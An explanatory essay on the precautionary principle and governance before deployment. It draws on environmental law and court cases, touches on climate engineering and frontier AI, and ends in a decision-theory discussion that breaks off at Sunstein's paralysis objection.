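# Precaution and governance before deployment, from the Oxford Principles for climate engineering to frontier AI

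## What do precaution and governance before deployment mean?

Lawmakers sometimes have to decide whether to regulate a new technology while the evidence of its dangers is still incomplete. The harm might be serious or nonexistent, and the technology may spread before research can show which. A law passed too early may forbid something useful, while one passed too late may have to restrict a technology that factories, customers and whole industries already depend on.

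The precautionary principle is a family of rules for dealing with possible serious harms. Under all of them, a lack of scientific certainty about a harm does not by itself justify inaction, and the stronger versions require action. Governance before deployment is the newer and narrower idea that nobody should decide to use a technology until institutions exist that can make that decision, review it and answer for it. It is the fifth of the Oxford Principles, a short code that British academics proposed for climate engineering in 2009. Lawmakers and researchers have since taken up similar ideas for the most capable AI systems. People often confuse the two principles, which concern different questions but can lead to the same advice.

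### Risk, uncertainty and the timing of rules

Economists credit Frank Knight with the distinction between risk, where outcomes have usable probabilities, and uncertainty, where they do not. Coal power is largely a matter of risk. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, gives an estimate of 13,200 deaths from respiratory illness due to coal-fired electricity in the United States in 2010, down from 23,600 in 2004. People can dispute such figures, but a regulator can use them in a calculation. A few experts also thought it worth seriously assessing whether heavy nuclei colliding in new particle accelerators at Brookhaven and CERN might set off a process that destroyed the Earth. That possibility was closer to uncertainty, because there was no record of similar events from which to estimate a frequency.

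*Social Control of Technological Risks* suggests that whether people call such a danger very improbable or unknowable depends on how Bayesian they are, meaning how willing they are to express any doubt as a number. A strict Bayesian can always give a probability, but this does not resolve the lawmaker's difficulty, because experts will give different probabilities when there is no track record to base them on.

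*Precautionary principle* (2021), from Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, describes a similar gradation in German environmental law. Damage that has already happened can only be repaired. The state must prevent damage that is foreseeable with reasonable probability, under a separate principle of "danger prevention". Precaution applies where knowledge of the nature, extent, probability or cause of the damage is incomplete. The agency calls this "risk prevention", so "risk" in German environmental law covers much of what Knight's followers call uncertainty.

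A state can also leave a technology alone and make whoever causes harm pay afterwards. Liability has an advantage over rules set in advance, because a court that judges harm after it happens does not have to forecast it. But liability works badly for slow harms. Decades can pass between the release of an air pollutant and the illness it causes, according to *The Legislative History of U.S. Air Pollution Control*, and by then the injuries may be massive and the company may no longer exist. Lawsuits are also so expensive that usually only the most severely injured people get effective representation. Compensation is also a poor substitute for what is lost when the harm is irreversible.

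### From *Vorsorge* to Rio and Wingspread

Most accounts of the precautionary principle begin in West Germany. *Who's Afraid of the Precautionary Principle?* (Percival 2006) traces it to the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, which took shape in the 1970s during work on legislation to stop air pollution from damaging forests. *Vorsorge* roughly means foresight, and also suggests good husbandry. *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle* (O'Riordan and Cameron 1994) goes further back, to an ideal of good household management that it places in a heyday of democratic socialism in the 1930s, though that date is hard to reconcile with Nazi rule from 1933.

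In 1984 the German Interior Ministry said that *Vorsorge*, or precaution, required avoiding damage in advance, doing research to detect dangers early, and acting even before science had reached a conclusive understanding. Percival describes *Vorsorge* as encouraging steady reductions in known environmental burdens without waiting for proof that a particular pollutant caused a particular disease, and stresses that it never required removing every risk regardless of likelihood or cost.

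The idea entered international agreements through declarations on the North Sea. In Bremen in 1984, the coastal states declared that they must not wait for proof of harmful effects before acting. In London in 1987, they accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances before there was clear evidence of a causal link. At the Earth Summit, 178 nations signed the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under its Principle 15, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. Percival reports that the American delegation insisted on the words "cost-effective", and that the English text uses precautionary "approach" while the official versions in several other languages use "principle".

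The best-known stronger text came from a meeting of 32 people in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. An American advocacy organisation and a foundation had invited them, and they included scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators, activists, a farmer and a state legislator. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) records their complaint that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt, and that once damage occurs, the victims have to prove what caused it. Their statement places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. The burden of proof is the duty to show that something is safe enough, or that it is harmful, and to bear the consequence if one cannot.

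| | Rio, Principle 15 (1992) | Wingspread statement (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | States, according to their capabilities | Governments, companies, communities, scientists, other individuals |
| Which threats count | Serious or irreversible damage | Harm to human health or the environment |
| State of the evidence | Short of full scientific certainty | Some causal links not fully established |
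| What follows | Uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures | People should take precautionary measures |
| Burden of proof | No rule | On the proponent of the activity |
| Procedure | No rule in Principle 15 | Open, informed and democratic, with affected parties and a look at all alternatives |

Under the Rio Declaration, a minister who declines to act cannot give scientific uncertainty as the reason, but may still argue that the measure costs too much for what it achieves. The philosopher Per Sandin, whom Percival follows here, calls such a text "argumentative" because it rules out one argument in a debate, and calls the Wingspread Statement "prescriptive" because it sets out what people should do.

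The Wingspread Statement gives less clear guidance than its reputation suggests. It calls for precautionary measures without setting a test of cost or a threshold for how serious the threat must be, but it also doesn't say how strong the measures must be, so a warning label might be enough. The statement gets its force from placing the burden of proof on an activity's proponents. It doesn't specify the standard of proof, though the Science and Environmental Health Network interprets the burden as a duty to vouch for an activity's "harmlessness", which hardly any activity could meet if the word were taken strictly. German law is milder, because as the Umweltbundesamt describes it, whoever causes a risk has to refute the indications of it only once those indications are plausible or serious.

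Copies of the Wingspread Statement differ by one word, which can change its meaning. The conveners' text applies where causal links are "not fully established scientifically", and the copy in IATP's *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) also includes "fully". Percival, who takes the sentence from a book by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, prints it without that word. A reader of Percival's version could take the statement to cover links for which there is hardly any evidence, not just those where the evidence falls short of complete proof.

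### The control dilemma

Both principles are responses to a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young enough to control, people do not know enough about its harmful social consequences to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

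Both halves of Collingridge's dilemma have the same cause. A technology's effects depend on what people build with it and how they rearrange their lives around it, so the effects become visible only as those arrangements form. The same arrangements then make the technology hard to change. Collingridge called this entrenchment, and *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) describes it as a web of interdependent technologies that keeps each one on its path. Later writers often call it lock-in. For example, industrial countries put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean up the exhaust.

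Liebert and Schmidt doubt three assumptions behind Collingridge's dilemma. The first is about time, and Collingridge is not very specific about what counts as early or late. The second is about knowledge, which he initially treats as factual prediction, leaving out what one can learn from the purposes that researchers and funders already have in mind. The third is about power. He pictures politicians applying control from outside, although people inside a research programme can also steer it.

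*Social Control of Technological Risks* finds the historical record less discouraging than the starkest form of the dilemma. A new machine may cause harm in a way that is already well understood, such as through smoke. Nuclear power and civil aviation can fail in ways too complex to calculate reliably, but they have limited numbers of sites or standard designs, competent operators and layers of backup. In the early 1970s, biologists worried that the first gene-splicing experiments might release a dangerous organism. They knew very little about the danger, but the work was easy to control because the researchers were few and relied heavily on public money. It stopped for an assessment and resumed under tighter laboratory rules. The article concedes that this may have been luck rather than good judgement. It finds that the hardest cases are newly discovered mechanisms of harm and technologies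 whose dangers depend on how people respond to them.

Collingridge himself did not think control was hopeless. Genus and Stirling find several remedies in his book, including keeping several technical options open and preferring many small installations to a few huge ones, so that mistakes remain correctable. If the dilemma is only a tendency, lawmakers can work on either half of it. Precaution lets them act with less knowledge. Governance before deployment builds the legal authority, expertise, administration and political support they need to act, while few people depend on the technology.

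### Whether to act, and who may decide

Precaution and governance before deployment are separate demands, and a country can meet either without the other. Precaution concerns whether a suspected harm justifies a measure, while governance before deployment depends on whether anyone can judge the evidence and enforce a decision, and has a recognised claim to do so on behalf of the people affected.

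The regulation of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, was a case of precaution without governance before deployment. In the 1970s the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorine from these gases could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to restrict them. Percival counts this as a rare instance of truly precautionary regulation, because governments acted before anyone had detected harm to public health. He also calls the risk entirely theoretical, but British scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. The gases had been on sale for decades by the time of the protocol, and no international body with the power to refuse had decided beforehand whether they could be used.

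An invented example shows the reverse. A licensing authority has a legal mandate, good scientists, public hearings and a right of appeal. A company applies to sell a new pesticide. Opponents present studies that suggest, but do not prove, serious and lasting damage, and a cheap safeguard is available. The authority replies that it does not act on unproven harms, and grants the licence without the safeguard. A competent institution has decided before use, and others can review its decision, but it has justified omitting the safeguard with the reason that Principle 15 rules out. The example is plausible, since *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that environmental impact assessment, which is supposed to inform such decisions, has often degraded into largely procedural requirements.

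Some systems combine precaution and governance before deployment. In the United States, a company may not market a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it on the basis of extensive tests. The agency can refuse approval, and the company bears the burden of proof. The Wingspread Statement's call for an open and democratic process also moves toward combining them, but it concerns how to apply precaution and does not forbid the use of a technology while no one is in a position to apply precaution.

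Good test results can remove the grounds for a precautionary measure, but they cannot provide the institution that governance requires. Even if scientists could show that a method of cooling the planet worked exactly as designed, somebody would still have to choose the temperature, and countries might not want the same one.

### Climate engineering and frontier AI

That example comes from climate engineering, also called geoengineering, which is deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate to counter warming. It includes both removing carbon dioxide from the air and solar radiation modification (SRM), which reflects sunlight away from the Earth. The most discussed form of SRM would spread fine particles in the stratosphere, much as large volcanic eruptions do. Nobody has yet done this on a scale that would alter the climate. The effects would cross borders. There is also a political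 danger that governments may lose the will to cut emissions if people believe a cheap remedy is available.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Current ones can write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer, and a small number of companies build them. Deployment means putting a technology to use. A developer can deploy a model by releasing it to the public or by using it inside the company before any release. A law that applies only at release does not cover this internal use.

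*Social Control of Technological Risks* lists both artificial intelligence and climate engineering as weakly defined technologies, meaning that one name covers many different activities and a law that relies on the name can easily cover too much or too little. The most important difference between them for governance before deployment is that AI is already in use around the world, while governments could still build institutions for SRM before its first large-scale use. For frontier AI, the rule that governance should come before deployment can therefore apply only to the next model or to a new kind of use.

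## What does the precautionary principle require of lawmakers?

A precautionary rule specifies a kind of harm, how much evidence of that harm is needed, what measure to take, and whether the authorities may or must take it. Per Sandin calls these four parts threat, uncertainty, action and command. Rules called the "precautionary principle" differ in all four, so a lawmaker cannot tell what a statute or treaty requires just from knowing that it is precautionary.

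### How each part changes the duty

An annex to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) reprints clauses from several treaties. The table compares three of them with Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement, the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health.

| Text | Harm | Evidence | Measure | Permitted or required |
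|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Convention on the north-east Atlantic (1992) | Hazards to health, harm to marine life, damage to amenities, interference with other uses of the sea | Reasonable grounds for concern, without conclusive proof of cause | Preventive measures | Required |
| UN climate convention (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage | Short of full scientific certainty | Precautionary measures, with regard to cost-effectiveness | States "should" act |
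| Biosafety Protocol (2000) | Possible harm from a living modified organism to biological diversity, taking health into account | Too little knowledge of how large the harm might be | A decision about importing the organism | Permitted |
| SPS Agreement, Article 5.7 | Risks to human, animal or plant health | Insufficient for a full assessment, but with some pertinent information | A provisional measure, followed by research and review | Permitted |

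Suppose a factory's waste fouls beaches every summer and may also harm fish. If the law applies the precautionary principle only to serious or irreversible damage, the fouled beaches probably don't qualify, and ministers have to consider whether the possible harm to fish does. Under the Paris Convention, the fouled beaches are enough to trigger the principle, because the convention covers damage to amenities.

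Changing the evidence a rule requires can loosen it in one respect and tighten it in another. In 1990 the North Sea states went beyond their 1987 declaration and promised to act even without scientific evidence to prove a causal link, but only on substances that are persistent, toxic and liable to build up in living things. They no longer needed proof that a substance had caused harm, but they had to know its properties.

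The difference between permission and duty matters most when a government would rather do nothing. The Biosafety Protocol's clause allows a country with doubts about a modified seed to refuse to import it, but doesn't require it to refuse. The Paris Convention requires a party with reasonable grounds for concern to take preventive measures, though the party chooses which ones. The European Commission counts funding research or informing the public as possible precautionary responses, so a duty to take some unspecified measure can require less than it seems to.

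### The European Commission's guidelines

Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, formerly Article 174 of the EC Treaty, requires the EU to base its environmental policy on the precautionary principle. The treaty does not define the principle, and in April 1999 the Council of member states' ministers asked the Commission, the EU's executive, for guidelines. The Commission's guidelines, published in February 2000, apply the principle to human, animal and plant health as well as the environment. The Commission also wanted to stop governments from using precaution as a disguise for protectionism. The guidelines do not change the treaty or any statute, although EU judges have since checked the Commission's own conduct against them.

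Once someone has identified a possible harmful effect, the first step is for scientists to assess it as completely as they can. They ask what the substance or organism can do, how the effect varies with the dose, who is exposed, and how likely and severe the harm is. They should also report what they do not know and which assumptions they used to fill the gaps. Precaution becomes relevant only if this assessment leaves the risk undetermined. The authorities should take account of a minority scientific view if the scientists who hold it are credible and reputable.

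The Commission separates precaution from the caution that scientists build into their estimates. Toxicologists, for example, show this caution when they divide a safe dose for animals by a safety factor before applying it to people. Officials apply precaution later, when they decide what to do about the remaining doubt. They need to know about the safety factor, or they may add another margin for doubt that the scientists have already covered.

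Whether to act is then a political decision about how much risk a society will accept, and the Commission considers doing nothing a possible answer. If the authorities act, they must follow the same general principles that apply to well-understood risks.

The first is proportionality, which means fitting the measure to the chosen level of protection without aiming at zero risk. If tighter controls or a provisional limit would protect people as well as a ban, the authorities should consider them, though sometimes only a ban is enough. The authorities must also consider harms that will not appear for ten or twenty years, because such risks can be reduced only at the time of exposure.

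Non-discrimination means treating comparable cases alike, wherever a product comes from. Consistency requires that measures against a poorly understood risk resemble those already in force in similar areas where the data are complete. A government that tolerates a well-studied solvent would therefore struggle to justify banning a newer one that it only suspects is equally dangerous.

The authorities should also examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, in the short and long term. The Commission wants an economic analysis where appropriate and feasible, but it also counts public acceptance of a measure as a consideration and gives health more weight than economic interests.

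A precautionary measure is provisional but has no automatic end date. It stays in place while the data remain inconclusive and the risk seems too high, and the authorities must re-examine it as research progresses. A provisional ban can therefore last indefinitely if nobody does the research. In its discussion of trade law, the Commission rejects tight budgets and political priorities as excuses for excessive delay.

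The last step is to decide who must produce the missing evidence. Medicines, pesticides and food additives need approval before sale in the EU, so the company must do the scientific work. For most other products, consumers and their associations have to demonstrate the danger, according to the official EU summary on EUR-Lex, *The precautionary principle*. The authorities can shift the burden to a producer case by case, but not as a general rule. This is much narrower than the Wingspread Statement, which puts the burden of proof on an activity's proponent as a general rule.

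### Virginiamycin and the limits of doubt

*Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (case T-13/99) concerned how much evidence a precautionary measure needs. Farmers added the antibiotic virginiamycin to feed to make animals grow faster. The fear was that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass this resistance to bacteria in people, so that related antibiotics would no longer cure certain dangerous infections. In 1997 and 1998 the World Health Organization and other expert bodies recommended ending the use of such antibiotics in feed, immediately or gradually, as Times Higher Education reported. Nobody had proved that the practice caused resistance in humans.

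Denmark banned the antibiotic virginiamycin in animal feed in January 1998. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition reviewed the Danish case and concluded that the drug posed no immediate risk to public health there. In December 1998 the Council nevertheless withdrew authorisation for virginiamycin and three other antibiotics as feed additives. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, challenged the decision before the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court.

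Pfizer also asked the court to suspend the ban while it heard the case. The court's president refused in June 1999, reasoning that economic interests could not outweigh the protection of public health, according to the European Court of Justice's press release *The President of the Court of First Instance rules that economic interests* (1999). The court rejected all of Pfizer's claims in September 2002, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's database of rulings.

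The judges accepted incomplete evidence because the precautionary principle applies, by definition, where science is uncertain. If the Council had needed conclusive proof that the risk was real and serious, it could not have acted until resistant infections appeared in patients.

But the judges also ruled out measures based on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning conjecture without scientific support. They reasoned that nobody can prove that adding antibiotics to feed carries no risk, now or in the future. If the possibility of harm were enough, the authorities could ban almost any product, and its maker could not produce evidence to rebut them.

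The evidence on virginiamycin fell between these limits. Scientists had found resistant bacteria in animals and could plausibly explain how the resistance might spread. A Danish experiment with live rats suggested that resistance could pass between bacteria in the gut. Scientists could not show whether, or how often, this made human infections harder to treat. The judges held that the Council could depart from its scientific committee's conclusion but had to give reasons of a comparable scientific level.

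The court did not quantify how much evidence is required. Its ruling shows that a mechanism, some experimental support and the concern of expert bodies were enough together, but not whether the mechanism alone would have been enough.

### Neonicotinoids and the current EU standard

Later litigation over neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides, further clarified the standard. In 2013 the Commission restricted three of them because of the danger to bees. The restrictions banned their use on maize, rapeseed and some spring cereals, but not on crops such as sugar beet (Insurance Journal, *EU Top Court Upholds Partial Ban on Bayer Pesticides*, 2021). Bayer and Syngenta sued that August (Bozzini and Stokes, *Court Upholds Restrictions on Neonicotinoids*, 2018). Both lost in the General Court in 2018, and only Bayer appealed.

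The European Court of Justice rejected Bayer's appeal in May 2021. The pesticide law concerned effects on colonies. Both sides accepted that danger to individual bees was correlated with danger to the colony, but nobody knew how many bees had to die before the colony suffered. The judges held that the Commission could act before scientists had found that threshold.

Bayer complained that the assessment had been rushed. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had to finish it by the end of 2012. The General Court had accepted that more time would probably have produced a better assessment, which might have shown that some suspected risks did not exist. The appeal judges replied that nobody can demand an exhaustive assessment where the science is uncertain. The Commission did not have to wait for studies in progress or give Bayer time to run new ones.

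The Commission first had to provide "solid and convincing evidence" that raised reasonable doubt about whether the insecticides still met the conditions for approval. The burden of proof then shifted to Bayer, which had to show that they did. The judges rejected Bayer's argument that the authorities should have to meet a higher standard of proof before restricting a product already on the market.

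The Commission had also restricted the spraying of leaves, although EFSA had examined only treated seeds and granules. This came close to relying on a hypothetical risk, which the *Pfizer* judges had ruled out. The Commission offered two explanations of how spraying could expose bees in a similar way. The first was that the chemical travels down through the plant from its leaves, but the General Court found the studies too weak to support this. It accepted the second, that spray falls on the soil, where the roots take it up and spread it through the plant. So authorities may extend evidence from one use to another only if they can reasonably assume that the risks are similar.

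Another dispute was over the ban on amateur gardeners using the insecticides. Bayer cited a survey in which, it claimed, about 80% of people read pesticide labels always or most of the time. The General Court checked the copy Bayer had supplied and found the figure was 66%. Neither side had established how often gardeners misused the products. The judges still accepted the ban, because the insecticides were highly toxic to bees and nobody checks what gardeners do. The political institutions could decide how much risk was acceptable and take into account whether controls were feasible.

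The requirement to examine costs and benefits is easy to meet. Bayer objected that the Commission had relied on a four-point summary of an industry study and lacked a full overview of alternative pesticides. The General Court had held that the Commission needed only to inform itself of the likely effects and take them into account, because precise calculations are usually impossible when the science is uncertain, and the appeal judges let this ruling stand. The reasoning is largely sound, but it leaves a company little chance of overturning a restriction by attacking the quality of the economic analysis.

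A Bayer spokesperson told Insurance Journal that the ruling gave the Commission "almost carte blanche" to review approvals on the slightest evidence. This is largely true of opening a review, which the judges said the Commission may do at any time, even without new scientific knowledge. The Commission still needs solid evidence to impose restrictions after a review, but it only has to raise a reasonable doubt, which is much easier than proving harm.

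The case also shows how legislation can turn a permission to act into a duty. Under the general EU principle, the authorities *may* act before a risk is fully apparent. Under the pesticide regulation, however, the Commission must change or withdraw a substance's approval once it concludes that the substance no longer meets the approval criteria.

Environmental groups have found it harder to make the Commission act. In February 2024 the General Court dismissed a challenge by Pesticide Action Network Europe, which argued that renewing the approval of the insecticide cypermethrin violated the precautionary principle, as Cuatrecasas' *Case Law* (2024) reports. The principle also binds lawmakers, and *Fact or Fiction*, an article on the *Blaise* case of 2019, examines what it requires when they write pesticide law. In that case the Court of Justice held that lawmakers must ensure that the authorities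 have enough information to assess the risks, and found that the existing regulation met this test. The rulings give the institutions wide discretion to restrict pesticides or to allow them.

### Provisional measures under trade law

WTO members may choose their own level of health protection, but measures under the SPS Agreement must normally rest on scientific principles and a risk assessment. Article 5.7 is an exception for cases where the evidence is insufficient. A government using it must meet four conditions:

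1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases its measure on the pertinent information available.
3. It seeks the additional information needed for a more objective assessment.
4. It reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

A measure breaches Article 5.7 if it fails any one of the article's requirements. The WTO's Appellate Body decides case by case what counts as a reasonable time for reviewing the measure, based partly on how hard the missing information is to obtain. The article makes research a condition of keeping the measure, so a government that restricts a product and then stops looking for evidence loses the exception, even if its original concern was reasonable.

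In *EC-Hormones*, the United States and Canada challenged the EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The EU argued that the precautionary principle supported the ban, but did not invoke the exception for provisional measures in Article 5.7. In January 1998 the Appellate Body held that the principle could not override the agreement's explicit requirement of a risk assessment, and ruled against the ban because the EU had not based it on an adequate one. The EU's general studies showed that the hormones could cause cancer, but did not sufficiently examine the danger from residues in the meat of treated cattle.

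The Appellate Body was more flexible about what a risk assessment can contain. The European Commission stresses that the Body rejected a lower panel's view that an assessment must be quantitative and establish a minimum degree of risk. Disagreement among qualified scientists may itself indicate uncertainty, and responsible governments commonly act with caution when lives are at stake. The EU lost because its evidence did not address the specific risk, and the Commission later faced a similar problem over the spraying of leaves.

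### Lead and benzene in American courts

American courts have usually dealt with precaution by interpreting individual statutes. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), a maker of lead additives challenged an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) order to reduce the lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act allowed the agency to regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Ethyl argued that this required proof of actual harm. The effect of car exhaust was difficult to isolate because people also absorb lead from food, water and paint.

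The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the order five to four. The majority held that a danger exists before any harm occurs, and that the less severe a harm is, the more probable it must be to count as a danger. The EPA could therefore draw conclusions from incomplete and conflicting studies without proving each step from exhaust pipe to illness. In 1977 Congress changed the wording to cover emissions that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health, so that the statute more clearly allowed the approach the majority had approved.

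The Supreme Court took a stricter line in a 1980 workplace safety case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, known as the *Benzene* case. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, the lowest level it considered feasible.

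The Court struck down the new limit, though no single opinion had a majority. Four justices held that OSHA first had to show that exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk. They did not require scientific certainty, and they allowed the agency to use cautious assumptions supported by reputable scientists. But OSHA could not assume the risk was significant and make industry prove otherwise. OSHA adopted the same limit again in 1987, this time with estimates of the risk.

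The two rulings are compatible, because the EPA had used uncertain evidence to judge the danger, while OSHA had relied on a general presumption about carcinogens. The *Benzene* test is still harder to satisfy than the EU's test for pesticides. The EU can restrict a pesticide if there is reasonable doubt about its safety, but under *Benzene* the agency must show that a significant risk is more likely than not.

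### Is precaution part of customary international law?

A treaty binds the states that join it, but customary international law can bind other states too. It arises when states generally follow a practice and accept it as a legal obligation. In 2000 the European Commission claimed that precaution had become a "full-fledged and general principle of international law", citing the growing number of treaties that contained it. The United States had disputed this in *EC-Hormones*, calling precaution an "approach" rather than a principle of law, and Canada had described it as still emerging. The Appellate Body declined to settle the question.

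States often include precaution in treaties, but this does not prove that they consider themselves bound by it without a treaty. Treaties also word it differently, and if one requires action while another only permits it, the two are weak evidence for a single rule that binds everyone.

The question came up again in 2011, in an advisory opinion on deep-sea mining from the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). The opinion was unanimous and the Chamber's first, according to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Renders Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 17* (2011). A company that wants to explore or mine the international seabed needs a state to sponsor it, and the International Seabed Authority's regulations already required sponsoring states to apply the precautionary approach, as Quimbee's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect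 to Activities in the Area* explains. The Chamber added that precaution is also part of the general duty of due diligence, which requires a state to make a serious effort to prevent harm from activities it controls. A state that disregards plausible signs of a risk fails this duty. The Chamber described a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, which implied that the process was not complete.

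The full ITLOS gave an advisory opinion on climate change in May 2024. The Convention on the Law of the Sea does not mention the precautionary approach, but the tribunal found it "implicit" in the convention's concept of marine pollution, which includes possible harmful effects, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Stringent Due Diligence, Duties of Cooperation and Assistance to Climate Vulnerable States*. Fietta's *ITLOS delivers unanimous advisory opinion on obligations of UNCLOS Parties* summarises the ruling as requiring states to apply the approach where scientific certainty is lacking. IISD's *ITLOS Clarifies State Obligations Under UNCLOS in Relation to Climate Change* reports that the tribunal also called the required standard of diligence "stringent", because greenhouse gases threaten serious and irreversible damage to the sea. The opinion interprets a treaty, so it does not show that precaution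 binds states independently of that treaty.

In its July 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) came closer to the question of whether precaution is customary law. It treated precaution as a guiding principle for interpreting other rules and held that it is not a standalone obligation within the climate treaties. It also agreed with the Seabed Disputes Chamber that precaution is part of the diligence required by the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm. Under that duty, states should not forgo or delay preventive action because of scientific uncertainty.

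Caroline Foster, a legal scholar, sees this as a thorough endorsement. In *Science and the Precautionary Principle*, she finds that precaution informs the court's reading of both treaties and custom. The court also expects states to use technologies that pose further risks with "prudence and caution", which she reads as a warning against unilateral action.

Foster is right about the reach of the opinion, but the ICJ did not declare precaution a separate customary rule. Precaution helps determine how much care a state must take under an existing duty, and the risk must still be one of significant harm to the environment. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the court had refused to infer from the precautionary approach that the burden of proof shifts to the other side. Advisory opinions are not binding, though courts and governments give them considerable weight. The best-supported position is therefore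 that customary law forbids states to ignore plausible signs of serious environmental harm but leaves them a wide choice of measures.

### A lawmaker's checklist

No single list fits every legal system, but a lawmaker who can show the following is in a strong position in most of them:

1. **Legal basis.** The statute or treaty covers this kind of harm, and either permits or requires action.
2. **A specific risk.** There is a plausible way for this product or activity to cause the harm, with scientific support for it. A general suspicion about similar things is usually too little.
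3. **An honest assessment.** Scientists have examined the available evidence and stated the gaps, their disagreements and any safety margins in their estimates. If the decision departs from their advice, it gives scientific reasons.
4. **The required degree of proof.** For an EU pesticide this is reasonable doubt about safety. Under the American workplace statute, a significant risk must be more likely than not.
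5. **A suitable measure.** It achieves the chosen level of protection, no milder measure would do as well, and comparable products face comparable rules wherever they come from.
6. **Costs on both sides.** The lawmaker has considered what may follow from acting and from waiting, even if nobody can calculate it precisely.
7. **A plan for the missing evidence.** The measure names who will do the research, and what findings would lead the authorities to tighten, relax or end it.

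## Can precaution be a consistent rule for decisions?

After working through that checklist, a lawmaker still has to choose whether to use a technology, delay it or give it up. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether precaution can guide this choice without contradiction. A small example is enough to explain most of their arguments.

Suppose a new technology yields 10 if it is safe and loses 50 if it is harmful, and the chance of harm is 10%. The units could be money, years of healthy life, or any other common scale for gains and losses. Nobody can reverse the harm once the technology is in use. A government can deploy it now, give it up permanently, or wait, which loses 2. During the wait, scientists may find out for certain whether the technology is safe, or they may learn nothing.

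| Choice | Result if safe | Result if harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10 | −50 | 4 |
| Wait, learn the truth, deploy only if safe | 8 | −2 | 7 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then deploy | 8 | −52 | 2 |
| Never deploy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### What the main rules advise

To find the expected value of a choice, the government multiplies each possible result by its probability and adds up the products. Deploying now has a 90% chance of yielding 10 and a 10% chance of losing 50, so its expected value is 9 − 5 = 4. Waiting reduces the expected value by 2. If the government learns the truth while it waits, it avoids the loss of 50, and the expected value is 9 − 2 = 7. If it learns nothing, it faces the same gamble, and the expected value is 4 − 2 = 2.

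Under the maximin rule, the government ignores probabilities and picks the choice whose worst result is the least bad. It never deploys, because a worst result of 0 is better than −2, −50 or −52. It even rejects the study that would settle the question, because the study costs 2. It would make the same choices if the chance of harm were one in a million. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses a similar example to show that maximin is implausible as a general rule, though several philosophers defend it for special cases.

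Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke argued in 1993 for minimax regret, a rule that gives some weight to lost benefits. The government compares each result with the best it could have achieved had it known the truth, then chooses the option whose largest gap is smallest. The gap could reach 50 if it deploys now and 10 if it never deploys. With the study, the gap is 2 whether the technology is safe or harmful, so the government waits for the results. Sven Ove Hansson objected that precaution means avoiding the worst outcome, which makes maximin the more precautionary of the two rules.

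The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that it can be worth giving up some benefit to delay a decision, even if the government has no special aversion to losses. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year. Both arguments concern decisions where the outcome is uncertain, the uncertainty may shrink with time, and at least one option is irreversible. In such cases, a government should give the reversible options an extra value, later called quasi-option value, because they leave it free to use what it learns.

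In the example, this extra value is 5, the difference between waiting with a study (7) and waiting without one (2). A government that ignores learning will value deploying now at 4 and waiting at 2. Adding the 5 raises the value of waiting to 7, which makes it the better choice. The case for delay therefore depends on whether the government learns anything during it. If it doesn't, deploying now is better whenever waiting loses any value. A provisional ban during which nobody does research has no quasi-option value.

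Real studies are rarely perfect. Suppose a study never raises a false alarm but may miss a real harm. Waiting is then worth 2 if the study never detects the harm and 7 if it always does, and the value rises evenly in between. Deploying at once is worth 4, so waiting is better only if the study would detect the harm more than 40% of the time. Even a perfect study is not worth waiting for if the delay alone would reduce the value by more than 5.

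The argument also depends on irreversibility. Suppose the government could deploy the technology, notice the harm early and withdraw it after losing 10 instead of 50. Deploying now would then be worth 9 − 1 = 8, which is more than the 7 from waiting for the study. In this example, learning by use is better than learning by study as long as the government can stop the losses before they reach 20. Delay can also be irreversible. Chisholm and Clarke point out that greenhouse gas emissions not prevented today stay in the atmosphere for a century or more.

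### Sunstein's paralysis objection

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Cass Sunstein (2003) argues that a strong precautionary principle cannot guide decisions. The principle he has in mind requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive. He calls it "literally paralyzing" because, in the cases that matter, every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk of this kind.

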